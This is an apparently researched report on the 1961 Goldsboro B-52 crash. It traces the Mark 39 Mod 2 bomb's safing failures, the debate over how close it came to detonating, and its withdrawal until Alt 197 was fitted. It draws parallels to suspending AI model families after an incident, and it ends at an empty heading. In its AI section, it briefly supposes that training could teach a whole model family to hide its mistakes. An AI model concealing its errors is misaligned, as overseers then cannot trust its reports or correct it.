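# Grounding a Whole Fleet After One Incident: The 1961 Mark 39 Red-Lining and the Suspension of AI Model Families

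## What happened at Goldsboro, and what does it mean to ground a fleet?

A United States Air Force B-52 bomber carrying two Mark 39 Mod 2 hydrogen bombs crashed near Goldsboro, North Carolina, in the early hours of 24 January 1961. Both bombs fell free as the aircraft broke up in the air, but neither exploded. Three of the eight crew died. Afterwards, Mark 39 Mod 2 bombs that lacked a safety modification called Alt 197 came off deployment and stayed in storage until they had it, so an accident to one aircraft stopped the use of bombs that had not been aboard. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) can face a similar choice when one model behaves dangerously and other models share its origin.

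### The flight and the crash

Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the Air Force's long-range bombers, kept some B-52s in the air with nuclear bombs aboard so that a surprise attack could not destroy every bomber on the runway. This practice was called airborne alert. By early 1961 SAC had flown more than 6,000 such missions, according to Grant (2011) in *AIR FORCE Magazine*. General Thomas Power, who commanded SAC, announced the missions publicly that January.

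The Goldsboro aircraft, a B-52G from nearby Seymour Johnson Air Force Base, was on one of these missions over the Atlantic and the East Coast. H. D. Bickelman, who worked for the weapons laboratory Sandia and reached the base that night, set out the order of events in *Accident Report of B52G Aircraft Crash Near Seymour Johnson Air Force Base* (1961). While the bomber was refuelling in flight, the tanker crew told the bomber's commander that fuel was leaking from the bomber's right wing, and broke off the refuelling. The pilot radioed the base, reported complete control of the plane, and was told to stay over the ocean and burn off the excess fuel. During the wait, the leak apparently became a major rupture. The aircraft lost 37,000 pounds of fuel in about two minutes.

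The crew still had control, and the base told them to come in over land and prepare to land. Normal procedure was to simulate the landing at about 10,000 feet to check that the aircraft would respond. The pilot was doing this when he lost control completely, apparently because all or part of a wing had come off. The commander ordered everyone out. Five men reached the ground alive, a sixth left the aircraft but did not survive the landing, and two died in the crash. Survivors reported that both bombs were still aboard when they left and that all the switches were in the normal "safe" position.

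The bomber then broke up at roughly 9,000 feet. Wreckage came down along a mile and a half of farmland about 12 miles north of Goldsboro, with the tail a mile from the wings and crew compartment. Both bombs left the aircraft sometime between the bail-out and the crash.

Other B-52s probably had the same weakness in the wing. The G and H models held fuel inside the wing structure, and engineers found that their wings bore about 60 percent more stress in flight than those of older models. A programme to strengthen them followed in 1964. The accident therefore had implications for both the type of bomber and the type of bomb.

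### The bombs

Each of the Goldsboro bombs, a Mark 39 Mod 2, had a yield of about 3.8 megatons. That is about 240 times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb, which Nuclear Weapon Archive, an online reference work, puts at 15 to 16 kilotons. The same source counts 700 Mark 39 bombs, built between February 1957 and March 1959 and retired between 1962 and 1966. That total covers three versions, with no separate count for the Mod 2, so the later restriction can have affected at most 700 bombs. The National Museum of the United States Air Force's *MK39 Nuclear Bomb* describes the type as "basically an improved MK15", with parachutes that gave the delivering aircraft more ways to release it.

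The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons*, a current handbook chapter, defines the terms "Mod" and "Alt." A Mod is a version of a basic design with different components that significantly change how the weapon operates. An Alt, short for alteration, is a change below that threshold. By this convention Alt 197 was a minor change, although it concerned the switch on which the bomb's safety depended. The Department tests and maintains Mods with common components as a single family, which is efficient, but it also plans for the accompanying risk that an unforeseen catastrophic failure could affect a whole family.

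The switch mattered so much because of the sealed pit. The pit is a bomb's core of nuclear material. In earlier weapons, this material sat in a separate capsule that stayed outside the bomb until arming. A bomb that fell without its capsule could still scatter debris if its ordinary explosives went off, but it could not produce a nuclear explosion. A sealed-pit bomb held its nuclear material permanently inside, surrounded by high explosive. This suited a command that wanted bombers ready to attack at any moment. It also meant that the protection physical separation had provided against an accidental nuclear explosion now had to come from electrical safing, the devices that keep current from reaching the wrong part of the weapon at the wrong time.

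Government officials already disagreed about how well it would do that work. The National Security Archive, a research group at George Washington University that obtains and publishes declassified records, collected several of the documents in *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014). In 1958 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's senior military officers, called the risk of an inadvertent detonation a "negligible factor". A briefing prepared for President Eisenhower that August stated that, with proper controls, the probability "approaches zero". But Sandia's own survey of the problem, in February 1959, was less confident. Its apparent author, the physicist Carl Carlson, wrote that safety was "fundamentally a matter of playing percentages" as long as the weapons had to be ready for use.

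Dropping a Mark 39 Mod 2 bomb in wartime would have started its firing sequence. As the bomb left its rack, a set of rods pulled out, starting batteries and a timer. Later steps required the bomb to fall some distance and then hit the ground. The crew used controls in the aircraft to set an arm/safe switch inside the bomb. Unless they had decided on an attack, the switch was meant to stay at "safe" and stop the bomb from firing even if every other step ran. On airborne alert, the rules required those controls to stay sealed at "safe", with pins holding the rods in place. At Goldsboro, the aircraft pulled out the pins and then the rods as it broke apart, which started the sequence in both bombs although nobody had chosen to drop them.

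The bomb from the rear bay left the aircraft at about 9,000 feet, and its parachute opened. The bomb landed upright, with its nose about 18 inches into the soil and the parachute hanging in the trees. The timer had run fully and the batteries had fired, but the arm/safe switch was at "safe" and the bomb did not detonate.

The other bomb fell with its parachute closed, probably from 2,000 or 3,000 feet, and broke apart in the ground before its timer had finished. It left a crater five feet deep and nine feet across, so people at the site first assumed that its high explosive had gone off, but the recovered pieces showed that it had not. The bomb's thermonuclear second stage, a large part of the weapon, is still in the waterlogged ground despite a long excavation.

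Published accounts disagree about which switch prevented a nuclear detonation. Both in 2014 and in a later collection of documents, the National Security Archive (2022) credited the T-249, a control in the aircraft. Bickelman credited the arm/safe switch in the bomb, and this must be right, because once a bomb had fallen away from the aircraft, only something inside it could interrupt the sequence. Fire had badly damaged the part of the wreck containing the aircraft's controls, so investigators could not establish how they had been set and inferred "safe" from the condition of the bombs. Which switch it was matters because Alt 197 replaced the one in the bomb and did not change the aircraft's controls.

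### Stopping a whole type

Fleet grounding means stopping the use of every unit of a type because they may share a fault that comes from a common design or origin. The order to stop usually comes before anyone knows whether the other units have the fault, or whether a fault caused the accident at all.

Two fleet groundings in late 1988 ended differently. After a B-1B bomber crashed in Texas that November, the Air Force grounded all its B-1Bs for inspection, which Strategic Air Command called a "normal precaution" after a major accident (*AF Grounds Its B-1B Fleet in Wake of Crash*, Los Angeles Times). A day later, 32 of the 98 aircraft were flying again, each after its own safety check (*B-1Bs Flying Again After Safety Checks*, Los Angeles Times, 1988). After a B-52 crashed in Michigan in December, the Air Force briefly grounded all 261 of its B-52s, then released the entire fleet while the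 cause of the crash was still unknown (*B-52 Grounding Lifted*, Los Angeles Times).

Return to service is the decision that ends a grounding, together with any conditions attached to that decision. The B-1B's return had a condition, which each aircraft met separately. The Air Force's reasons for releasing the B-52s cannot have included the correction of a known cause.

The Mark 39 Mod 2 was red-lined, which is narrower than being grounded. Red-lining means taking a weapon type off deployment and storing it until a stated fault is corrected, so the condition for return is set from the start. Here the condition was a retrofit, a change made to units already in service rather than to the design of future ones. Retrofits are slower because somebody has to reach every bomb, open it and fit the part.

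Suspending a weapon type takes bombs away from commanders who planned on having them, and in January 1961 SAC considered round-the-clock readiness essential. But Carlson's survey had already noted that an accidental nuclear explosion, besides the deaths it caused, could bring public and diplomatic reactions that led to a "disastrous curtailment of military readiness and nuclear capability". Even an officer who cared only about readiness therefore had some reason to accept a short suspension to avoid a much longer one.

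### The terms for AI

In this report, an AI model is a computer program whose behaviour comes from training. Programmers write the general structure, and the rest depends on a very large set of numbers called parameters or weights. In training a language model, the program repeatedly predicts the next piece of a text, and a procedure measures the error and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. After enough repetitions the model can answer questions or write software. Nobody programs those abilities line by line, and developers only partly understand how the weights produce them. A developer with a misbehaving model often has no equivalent of the suspect switch that the Sandia engineers could take out of a bomb and examine on a bench.

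Developers usually train a model in stages. They first make a base model, which learns from a broad mass of text and other data, and then train it further to follow instructions, refuse certain requests or do a particular kind of work. One base model can therefore become several products. A model family is a group of models that share an origin, such as a base model, training data or a training method. A fault in any of these can affect every model that shares it. For example, if the examples used in later training reward a model for hiding its mistakes, every model trained on them may learn to do so, even if the base models differ.

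A service with millions of users runs many copies of one model, all with identical weights, so a fault in the weights of one copy is in all of them. The copies are more alike than any two bombs off a production line can be, although different instructions, connected tools or chance may keep the fault from showing in most conversations. Different models in a family are less alike than copies of one model. Further training may have removed a fault from one, left it in another and made it worse in a third. The Mark 39 raised a similar problem of scope. In February 1961, the National Security Archive noted, Sandia's analysts recommended rapid modification for the whole "MK 15/39 family" on airborne alert, which included more than the version that had crashed.

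Deployment means making a model available for real use, whether by customers or inside the developer's own company. A model that customers can no longer reach may therefore still be deployed, writing code or running experiments for the people who built it. Suspension means stopping the deployment of one model or a family, with the possibility of return. A permanent withdrawal is called a retirement. Many developers also publish a safety framework, a set of rules specifying which risks require which safeguards and which require a halt.

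A rollback replaces a deployed model or piece of software with an earlier version. This can be quick for a model on the developer's own servers, and users keep a working service. It helps only if the earlier version lacks the fault. If both versions come from the same base model, the developer needs to check this, because the fault may have existed before the incident revealed it.

All of this assumes that the developer controls every copy of the model. A developer that publishes a model's weights for download gives up that control, because anyone may have saved them and the developer cannot recall them. It can stop offering the download and warn users, and hosting companies can agree to remove the model, but copies on private machines will keep running. The Air Force could move its bombs into storage because it had custody of them. For an open-weight model, the nearest equivalent to grounding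 has to happen before publication.

With both bombs and AI models, someone has to decide on incomplete evidence whether to suspend units that have not failed. At Goldsboro, the switch meant to prevent an explosion worked, but that whole version of the bomb was still withdrawn from deployment until it had a different switch. When does one failure justify suspending every unit of a type, and what should end the suspension?

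## Why did one accident count against every bomb of the type?

Every unmodified Mark 39 Mod 2 came under suspicion because the accident exposed a weakness in the design. As the aircraft broke up, it did to both bombs much of what a crew would have done in a real attack, and they responded largely as designed. Any other bomb of the same build could have done the same. The officials who withdrew the bombs left no known statement of their reasoning, so it has to be inferred from what engineers found when they took the two Goldsboro bombs apart.

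### What the post-mortem found

Sandia's engineers wrote two reports in February 1961. One was Bickelman's *Accident Report of B52G Aircraft Crash Near Seymour Johnson Air Force Base*. J. M. de Montmollin and W. R. Hoagland wrote the other, a longer analysis, after some components had reached the laboratory. The National Security Archive (2022) has published both, including details that censors had cut from an earlier release.

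An ordinary bomb usually has a physical break in its explosive parts that closes only when the bomb is about to be used, but the Mark 39 relied on a break in its wiring. Pulling out the rods drove a small generator, and a single pulse from it started a 28-volt battery and a timer. Once the bomb had fallen far enough, a pressure switch closed and let current from the 28-volt battery flow to the arm/safe switch. If that switch was on "arm", the current then turned the high-voltage safing switch, which connected the firing unit to a 2,500-volt battery. After 42 seconds, the timer started the 2,500-volt battery, which charged the firing unit. When the bomb hit the ground, a crush switch in the nose released the charge into the detonators.

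The arm/safe switch was on "safe", so the current stopped there. The high-voltage safing switch did not turn, and the firing unit had no charge to release.

| Part | Bomb that came down by parachute | Bomb that fell free |
|---|---|---|
| Safing pins | Pulled out | Pulled out |
| Low-voltage battery | Live | Live |
| Pressure switch | All contacts closed | Two contacts closed |
| Timer | Ran its full 42 seconds | Stopped after 12 to 15 seconds |
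| High-voltage battery | Live | Never started |
| Arm/safe switch (MC-772) | On "safe" | Indicator on "arm", but contacts never got there |
| High-voltage safing switch | On "safe" | Destroyed on impact |

The safing pins should have stopped all of this at the start. A lanyard connected them to the crew compartment so the crew could pull them out in flight. On the parachuted bomb, the pin holes were undamaged, which Bickelman took to mean that the pins had slid straight out, much as if someone had pulled the lanyard on purpose. In fact, the force of the breakup had pulled it. General Power had complained about the lanyards two years earlier in a letter to the Air Force chief of staff, which the National Security Archive has also published. But he thought the chance of an accidental detonation was "extremely remote", and wanted an arrangement that would work better in operations.

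The rules for airborne alert also required a sealed lock on each bomb rack. The lock on the free-falling bomb's rack never opened, but it made no difference because the bomb apparently left the aircraft with its rack and came loose lower down. Searchers found the rack about a mile from the bomb, near the aircraft's tail. It was largely intact, with its own safing pins in place and a large piece of the aircraft still attached to one side. The timer could not start until the bomb separated from the rack, which would explain why it ran for so short a time.

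After three days of digging, the people at the site reached the free-falling bomb's arm/safe switch and were alarmed to find its indicator pointing to "arm". Jack ReVelle, an officer in the disposal team, later recalled hearing the news from a sergeant. An electrical check soon afterwards showed that the switch was in neither the "arm" nor the "safe" position. Sandia engineers opened it and found that the impact had turned the indicator drum and torn the switch's rotating wafers away from its contacts. All the evidence suggested that the contacts had never moved to "arm", and the switch was too badly damaged to close the circuit even if they had.

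The free-falling bomb would not have exploded even with a working switch set to "arm", because it hit the ground before the timer could start the high-voltage battery. The parachuted bomb came much closer to exploding. Readers of the 1961 analysis can easily get this wrong. The National Security Archive, for example, at first named the free-falling bomb as the close call and corrected itself after hearing from Eric Schlosser, a journalist who had written a book on nuclear accidents.

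### From two bombs to the whole type

De Montmollin and Hoagland concluded that the arm/safe switch had worked as designed in both bombs, but that nobody could rely on the safing pins to keep the firing sequence from starting in a similar accident. They wanted the whole Mark 15/39 family modified as fast as possible, and based their advice on an examination of only two bombs from one aircraft.

Two bombs were enough to support this conclusion because Sandia's engineers found no defect in the firing system, such as a cracked part or a bad joint, that made either bomb differ from its drawings. The sensible response to a defect of that kind is to inspect the other units and return the sound ones to use, as the Air Force did with its B-1B bombers in 1988. In the two Mark 39s, by Bickelman's account, the components that had an opportunity to act did so as expected. The one oddity was that the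 free-falling bomb's parachute stayed closed even though the devices that should have released it had operated. Bickelman could not explain this, but it had no bearing on the safing pins. An inspector checking the rest of the stockpile against its drawings would therefore have passed every bomb, including those most likely to behave like the parachuted one.

Most of the bomb's safeguards responded to its motion. They registered that it had left the rack, had fallen some distance, had been falling for 42 seconds and had struck something. In *One in a Million, Given the Accident*, a 2014 paper, the Sandia engineer Jason Weaver points out that such devices cannot easily distinguish an accidental drop from a deliberate one. Only the safing pins and the arm/safe switch depended on what the crew had decided to do. But because of the lanyard, a pull from the front of the aircraft could remove the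 pins, whatever caused it.

This undermined an argument senior officers had relied on. When the Joint Chiefs of Staff dismissed the risk of an accidental detonation in 1958, one of their reasons was that a sealed-pit weapon needed "four separate control mechanisms" to detonate, according to the National Security Archive. If each of four safeguards failed independently in one accident out of a hundred, all four would fail together in one accident out of a hundred million. But that calculation doesn't apply if a single event can defeat several safeguards. At Goldsboro the breakup pulled the pins and dropped the bomb, and the fall then triggered the pressure switch and the timer without any separate failure.

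The sample was still tiny, too small to show that the arm/safe switch was reliable, even though it had held in both bombs. If such a switch moved to "arm" in half of all breakups, and each one did so independently, both would still hold in one crash out of four. Weaver describes how Sandia's safety engineers came to a similar view of the whole record in the late 1960s, when they decided that too few weapons had been through accidents for anyone to calculate the odds of surviving the next one.

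The two safing-pin failures were stronger evidence mainly because the engineers could see how they had happened. The explanation applied to any Mark 39 that hung in a B-52 with its pins on a lanyard. Both sets of pins came out in the same breakup, so the two failures amounted to a single trial, and another aircraft might break up in a way that snapped the lanyard or left the pins in place. This limits the conclusion only slightly, because the crash proved that a breakup could start the firing sequence, and for a hydrogen bomb that was reason enough to want a better safeguard than pins.

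Every Mark 39 also depended, by design, on one switch. In 1955 two Sandia engineers who led weapon projects had disagreed about how much switching a sealed-pit bomb needed. Don Cotter, responsible for the future Mark 28, wanted both a low-voltage and a high-voltage arm/safe switch. Lee Hollingsworth, responsible for the Mark 15 and Mark 39, thought the low-voltage one was enough. Neither gave way, and both approaches went into the stockpile. The Mark 39 did have a high-voltage safing switch, but the current that turned it came through the arm/safe switch. Anything that wrongly moved the arm/safe switch to "arm" would have turned the other switch too, so the two did not provide independent protection.

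### The modification that neither bomb had

The remedy, Alt 197, won approval in January 1960, a year before the crash. In early 1957 Donald Quarles, the Secretary of the Air Force and a former president of Sandia, had become concerned about the safety of sealed-pit weapons. The Klee Committee, a board of military officers under Navy captain William Klee, then examined 14 sealed-pit projects. In less than seven weeks it made 18 recommendations, some of which called for basic changes to Sandia's designs. People at the laboratory grumbled about nit-picking, but Sandia and the two laboratories that designed the nuclear parts spent about a year on their response. Alt 197 came out of the reviews that followed.

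After the new switch was approved, Air Force personnel still had to install it in the bombs, using a kit Sandia had designed. Some Mark 39 Mod 2s had the switch by January 1961. The two bombs at Goldsboro had each received three other alterations, but not the new switch.

Alt 197 replaced the MC-772 arm/safe switch with the MC-1288. When set to "safe", the old switch blocked current from a low-voltage battery that might already be live. The new one was also meant to keep the generator's pulse from starting that battery at all. In a repeat of Goldsboro, the rods would still come out and the generator would still fire, but the battery would not start, so the bomb would have no current to turn its other switches. A crash in California a few weeks later tested this. Because an accidental pull on the rods should no longer matter, the bomb would not need its safing pins or lanyards.

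The accident confirmed a concern that had already led to a fix, so Sandia's engineers did not have to devise one under pressure or argue about whether one was possible. The Air Force could say on the day it withdrew the bombs exactly what each one needed. The situation was also uncomfortable, because a bomber had been flying over the East Coast with two bombs that lacked a safety change approved a year earlier.

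### How close was the parachuted bomb to exploding?

Engineers and historians have argued about this ever since, although they mostly accept the same facts. Bickelman wrote that the safety features of both bombs "behaved in a normal manner" and called the arm/safe switch "the primary safing device". On this view, the bomb was in no great danger of detonating, because it had a switch meant to prevent that and the switch worked.

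According to ibiblio's *Brush with Catastrophe?*, a University of North Carolina physicist named Schroeer doubted that either bomb could have gone off by accident. A contributor to the online discussion *Atom bomb nearly exploded over North Carolina in 1961* argues that neither bomb was one step from detonation, because the pressure switch and the high-voltage safing switch also stood in the way. That conclusion is right for the free-falling bomb but not for the parachuted one, because its pressure switch had closed and its safing switch depended on current from the arm/safe switch.

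The best-known case for alarm comes from a 1969 memo on the accident by Parker Jones, a Sandia supervisor. Jones was partly correcting the physicist Ralph Lapp, who had told the public that the fall set off five of a bomb's six interlocks and had greatly overstated the bomb's yield. Jones counted four safety mechanisms, three of which the breakup and fall had damaged or activated. The fourth was "one simple, dynamo-technology, low voltage switch", as Weaver quotes him. Jones thought it credible that a short circuit during a mid-air breakup could send current down the wire that moved the switch to "arm", and he judged the Mark 39 Mod 2 not safe enough for airborne alert in the B-52.

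R. N. Brodie made the same point in a 1987 Sandia review. A 28-volt signal from the aircraft moved the switch, but any other source of 28 volts would also move it. The wire that carried the signal could be tens of feet long, and no one could be sure that a burning or disintegrating aircraft would never put 28 volts on it. Brodie concluded that if the parachuted bomb's switch had moved to "arm" before the breakup, there would have been a nuclear detonation.

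Brodie is less reliable on the rest of the accident. *The final switch* (Alex Wellerstein, 2013) reproduces an extract in which Brodie says that the pin came out of only one bomb and that the high explosive in the other detonated on impact. The 1961 examinations contradict both statements. These mistakes do not affect the argument about stray current, which depends on how the switch worked and on what had happened to similar switches elsewhere.

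Weaver lists several causes of accidental operation of the arm/safe switch, including loose wires, short circuits, and crew members who bumped the control or played with it out of boredom. Jones knew of several weapons that had flown with the switch enabled. In an internal Sandia film that Wellerstein describes, an engineer gives the total as "some 30-some incidents" in which somebody or something had accidentally operated a ready/safe switch, another name for the arm/safe switch. Sandia's engineers gave aircraft-delivered weapons priority in a safety review in the 1970s, partly because of what the laboratory's *Final Development Report for the B61-7 Bomb* calls the "frequency of Ready/Safe Switch incidents".

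The thirty-odd known incidents show that the switch could move when nobody intended it to, so "it worked as designed" cannot settle whether the design was good enough. The film's engineer did not say how many flights or years the incidents covered, but we can estimate a rough upper limit. If all of them had occurred on SAC's 6,000 or more airborne alert missions up to early 1961, the rate would be about one per 200 flights. The actual rate of known incidents was probably lower, since some must have involved other aircraft and later years, though crews may also have missed or failed to report some. On this evidence, it was unlikely that a switch on the Goldsboro aircraft had already moved to "arm" when the wing failed.

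Jones was concerned about a different danger, that the breakup itself could cross the wires, so that the same event could both drop a bomb and arm it. The record of ordinary flights provides little evidence about that danger. The parachuted bomb may have been vulnerable to such a fault even after it left the aircraft. Its low-voltage battery was live for most of the fall and supplied 28 volts, the same voltage that moved the arm/safe switch, so damaged wiring inside the case could in principle have connected the two. Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, seems to have had this kind of failure in mind at a meeting in January 1963. According to meeting notes that Wellerstein quotes, McNamara attributed the escape to "the failure of two wires to cross". No one has shown how likely the wires were to cross. The only direct evidence from the crash is that the two switches held, which is compatible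 with either a remote chance or an alarming one.

The parachuted bomb was therefore one switch away from a nuclear explosion, but the number of remaining safeguards doesn't tell us how probable an explosion was. Nobody found any sign that the switch had begun to move, so it would be wrong to say that the bomb almost went off in the sense that the switch almost moved.

The case for modifying every bomb did not depend on settling this. De Montmollin and Hoagland thought the switch had worked, but they still wanted the change made as fast as possible because the pins had failed and safety now depended too much on the remaining safeguards. Jones and Brodie gave a reason to go further than Alt 197. Alt 197 would keep the bomb's own battery dead while the new switch stayed on "safe", which removed one possible source of stray current. But it left the aircraft's controls unchanged, so a 28-volt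 signal could presumably still operate the new switch. If stray current from the aircraft moved the switch to "arm" while the bomb hung in the bay, the bomb would lose the protection of both the switch and the dead battery.

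## What was taken out of service, and what ended the restriction?

Almost everything known about the red-lining comes from one short paragraph in Stevens (2001), *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories*, where S2C stands for safety, security and control. Stevens wrote that "the inventory of this particular type of bomb" came off deployment and went into igloos, which are earth-covered bunkers, until the alteration was complete. Stevens did not record who gave the order, when they gave it, how many bombs it covered or how long the bombs stayed in storage, and these details are not in any other known document.

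### How far can we rely on Stevens?

William Stevens spent about thirty years as an engineer in the nuclear weapons programme, but he was not directly involved in the red-lining. In January 1961 he was a new supervisor at Sandia, working on warhead electrical systems across the hall from the bomb specialists, and by his own account he appreciated little of what they did. That August he took over the laboratory's weapon system safety work from Delfred Olson, who had helped to analyse the Goldsboro bombs. Within a few years he also took over the arm/safe switch work that de Montmollin had led. He therefore probably learned of the red-lining from people who had dealt with it at the time, though his history appeared forty years after the crash.

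Secrecy also left the account incomplete. While Stevens was drafting, the Department of Energy issued guidance that classified any detail about a weapon accident beyond what the government had already released. He kept his comments on Goldsboro for a classified version. In the version now public, he copied the official summary of the crash, declined to discuss the examination of the bombs, and added the paragraph about Alt 197. The National Security Archive, which requested the history in 2014, noted that a complete account would need more about the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the civilian agency responsible for building nuclear weapons, and about the Secretary of Defense's office and the military commands. The order to withdraw the bombs very probably came from one of these bodies.

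Documents from 1961 don't settle the matter. According to Bickelman's *Accident Report of B52G Aircraft Crash Near Seymour Johnson Air Force Base*, he and Ross Speer of the AEC went from the crash site to Washington, where they briefed Brigadier General A. W. Betts at the AEC and General Loper in the Pentagon's atomic energy office. Officials who could have demanded a withdrawal had heard the findings in person within about a week of the crash, but Bickelman did not mention any restriction.

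The Defense Atomic Support Agency's *Accidents and Incidents Involving Nuclear Weapons* (1967), a list of mishaps that this Pentagon agency circulated to commanders, mentions no hold order after Goldsboro. For many minor mishaps, the agency recorded what had changed afterwards. When a wheel failed on a trailer carrying a Mark 39 Mod 2 in 1960, for example, it noted a new speed limit of five miles an hour. The Goldsboro entry has no such note and ends by stating that the cause is unknown "at this time". The agency was still printing that sentence in October 1967, so evidently nobody had updated the entry since early 1961, and the omission is weak evidence that no order was issued. An official SAC history from 1988 leaves out Goldsboro altogether, stating that the command's alert operation had been without incident until 1966.

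### Which bombs came off deployment?

The public version of Stevens's paragraph does not name the bomb, but the mention of Alt 197 identifies it. Read literally, "the inventory" means every bomb of the type, including those that already had the new switch. Later summaries of the accident narrow this to the bombs that lacked Alt 197. The narrower reading makes better sense, because there was no reason to restrict a bomb that already had the new switch, but it is an inference about what sensible officials would have done, and Stevens did not write it.

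On either reading, the withdrawal was harsher than the rapid retrofit that de Montmollin and Hoagland had recommended, since it took bombs away from their users. The National Security Archive's summary of their report does not mention a withdrawal. The red-lining may also have included bombs that never flew on airborne alert. The B-47, a smaller bomber than the B-52, also carried the Mark 39 Mod 2. In the summer of 1960, the Defense Atomic Support Agency recorded a faulty hoist on a B-47 that had just taken one aboard. If the whole inventory went into storage, B-47 units lost bombs because of a B-52 accident.

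We can only put limits on the number of bombs withdrawn. It was at most 700, minus any that already had the new switch and stayed in service. Airborne alert used far fewer. SAC was launching 12 armed bombers a day at the time of the crash, so if each carried two bombs, as the Goldsboro aircraft did, a day's flights carried 24. Most of the withdrawn bombs must therefore have been on the ground when the order came, either loaded on waiting aircraft or in storage. This may also explain how SAC could withdraw a type of bomb without cancelling flights, since a few dozen modified bombs would have been enough even if SAC used no other type.

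### What did a bomb need before it could return?

The Mark 39 needed Alt 197. The kit already existed, so officials did not have to wait for an investigation to finish or decide how much risk to accept.

An order issued a few months earlier for another bomb had a similar condition. In late 1960 a crew was inspecting a Mark 7, an older type in which a mechanism moved the nuclear core into place. Contacts on a connector stuck out too far and gouged an explosive component, leaving about a quarter teaspoon of powder. Three other incidents had involved the same contacts. The Defense Atomic Support Agency reported a "hold order" on two versions of the bomb and one version of the related warhead. Crews could operate the mechanism only in an emergency, or once during loading to move it to the "out" position. The hold would end when Alt 209 had replaced the connector.

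The Mark 7 order stopped one dangerous operation without requiring anyone to put the bombs in storage. A similar order was impossible for the Mark 39, because the danger came from an aircraft breaking up in flight, which no order could forbid. The nearest equivalent was to keep the bombs out of aircraft.

Neither condition makes clear whether a bomb could return to service once it had the alteration or only after every bomb had it. The best evidence on the Mark 39 comes from the crash of another B-52 near Yuba City, California, on 14 March 1961, 49 days after Goldsboro. Censors removed the bomb type from the Defense Atomic Support Agency's entry, but the agency recorded that both bombs aboard had the MC-1288, the switch that Alt 197 installed. SAC was therefore flying modified bombs by then.

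The most plausible account is that bombs returned to service one at a time, because technicians installed the kit in one bomb at a time and holding back a finished bomb would have reduced readiness without making anyone safer. The bombs in the Yuba City crash on 14 March are consistent with this, but they may have had the new switch before January and never have come off deployment. Technicians could even have finished the entire inventory by the time of the crash, or the order to withdraw the bombs, whose date is unknown, could have come after it. The crash does make it unlikely that every Mark 39 Mod 2, modified or not, sat in a storage igloo for many months until the last one was ready.

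We also don't know whether anyone tested each bomb after the new switch went in. The Defense Atomic Support Agency's list includes an installation mistake. While converting an inert Mark 6 bomb to a later version, somebody connected a high-voltage wire to the wrong place. A test then left an electrical charge in the bomb's firing circuit, with no path for it to drain away. Crews used the bomb for loading practice, and when it came back for inspection, the wires that would have set off half of its detonators had fired. The case shows that confirming a kit is installed doesn't confirm that it works.

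Moving bombs into storage, and then out again for the retrofit, also carried some risk. The agency listed at least five handling mishaps with Mark 39 Mod 2s between June 1960 and February 1961. In one, a badly attached hoist cable came free and a bomb fell while a crew was loading it into a cargo aircraft. In another, a bomb's fin struck the arch of a storage igloo as a driver towed the bomb out. None of the mishaps caused an explosion. The handling risks were much smaller than the risk of another aircraft breaking up in flight, but they are a reason to withdraw a weapon only when the fault is serious enough to justify the extra handling.

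### Why did the bombs still lack an approved part?

The crash came a year after Alt 197 was approved. Stevens knew of no procedure in the nuclear weapon safety community for checking whether safety retrofits were installed on time, and he added that this was perhaps still true when he wrote.

This was partly due to how officials reviewed weapon safety. Under a Pentagon directive of June 1960, study groups in each military service reviewed each weapon together with its aircraft or missile, crews and procedures. Their work led to safety rules, and both Air Force headquarters and the AEC had approved the rules under which the Goldsboro bombs were flying. Sandia supplied a technical adviser, who had no vote and, according to Stevens, was the only technically trained person in the room in most studies. The job involved long absences and frustrating arguments, and many advisers soon moved on or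 resigned.

This system was better at setting rules than at following up on hardware. The next scheduled examination of a weapon in service, an Operational Safety Review, would have found the missing switches, but it usually came years later. Stevens wrote that in retrospect "someone could have suggested a Special Safety Study", but he did not describe what that would have involved. Presumably it would have brought the examination forward, and a group meeting in 1960 could have asked why bombs without the new switch were still going on airborne alert.

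The information for such a check existed. Bickelman identified the Goldsboro bombs by serial number and listed the alterations on each, so somebody must have kept records for individual bombs. But nobody seems to have been responsible for combining those records and asking about delays. The Air Force may have tracked its own progress in ways that Sandia's engineers never saw, but if so, the tracking did not stop unmodified bombs from being flown.

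Missing alterations were sometimes discovered only after an accident. Around the time of the Goldsboro crash, a Mark 28 bomb spent about two minutes in a fuel fire aboard a parked F-100D fighter. The Defense Atomic Support Agency noted that this bomb also lacked an alteration, Alt 202. The agency did not explain what Alt 202 would have changed, so the omission may have mattered less than the one at Goldsboro.

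The weapons complex could work faster when it had to. In 1961, kits for the first coded locks reached Air Force missile units about seven months after the AEC authorised the money. Stevens regarded this as a remarkable feat. The locks kept a weapon from operating until someone supplied the right signal, and they had powerful sponsors, including a congressional committee worried about who controlled American weapons in Europe. No known document shows anyone of that rank pressing for Alt 197 before the crash.

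### What kept flying?

The red-lining did not interrupt airborne alert. The Goldsboro aircraft was part of Cover All, an operation that SAC had begun only nine days before the crash and that doubled the number of daily flights. Cover All ran until the end of March. Three similar operations followed, each starting the day after the previous one ended. Chrome Dome, the best-known form of airborne alert, replaced the last of them on 6 November. According to Arms Control Wonk (2013), a blog on nuclear weapons policy, the Pentagon stopped the practice only after a B-52 crashed in Greenland in January 1968.

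The B-52G also stayed in service, although its wing, not the bombs, had caused the accident. The wing repairs of 1964, made under Boeing proposal ECP 1050, also covered other parts prone to fatigue. The Air Force replaced fuselage skin and some of the long structural beams in 1966, and a programme to make the aircraft more stable in flight followed in 1967. It is unclear from the accounts of the bombs whether crews flew the G models under any limits before the wing repairs. But for some time SAC evidently accepted that another wing might fail, as long as the aircraft was not carrying an unmodified Mark 39.

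There are at least two reasons to treat the bomb more strictly than the aircraft. First, a wing failure could kill a crew and people on the ground, but a 3.8-megaton explosion could have killed far more people. Second, restricting the bomb was less disruptive, because its new switch came in a kit and SAC had other bombs to use in the meantime. Strengthening the wings meant rebuilding the main structure of SAC's newest bombers, and grounding them until then would have removed a large part of the force that airborne alert was supposed to protect. Neither reason appears in any known order, so we can't tell how much either one mattered.

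Other weapons with related weaknesses also stayed deployed. In the summer of 1961, a crew was checking a missile with a Mark 28 warhead aboard a B-52G when warning lights began to blink. Technicians traced the trouble to two connector pins that had shorted together. According to the Defense Atomic Support Agency, 28 volts was reaching the plug that led to the warhead even though the selector was on "safe", and one of the weapon's switches was turning continuously. Stray current of this kind later worried Jones and Brodie. Withdrawing the Mark 39 did not address this electrical hazard, which also affected other types of weapon.

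### The B27: withdrawn without a crash

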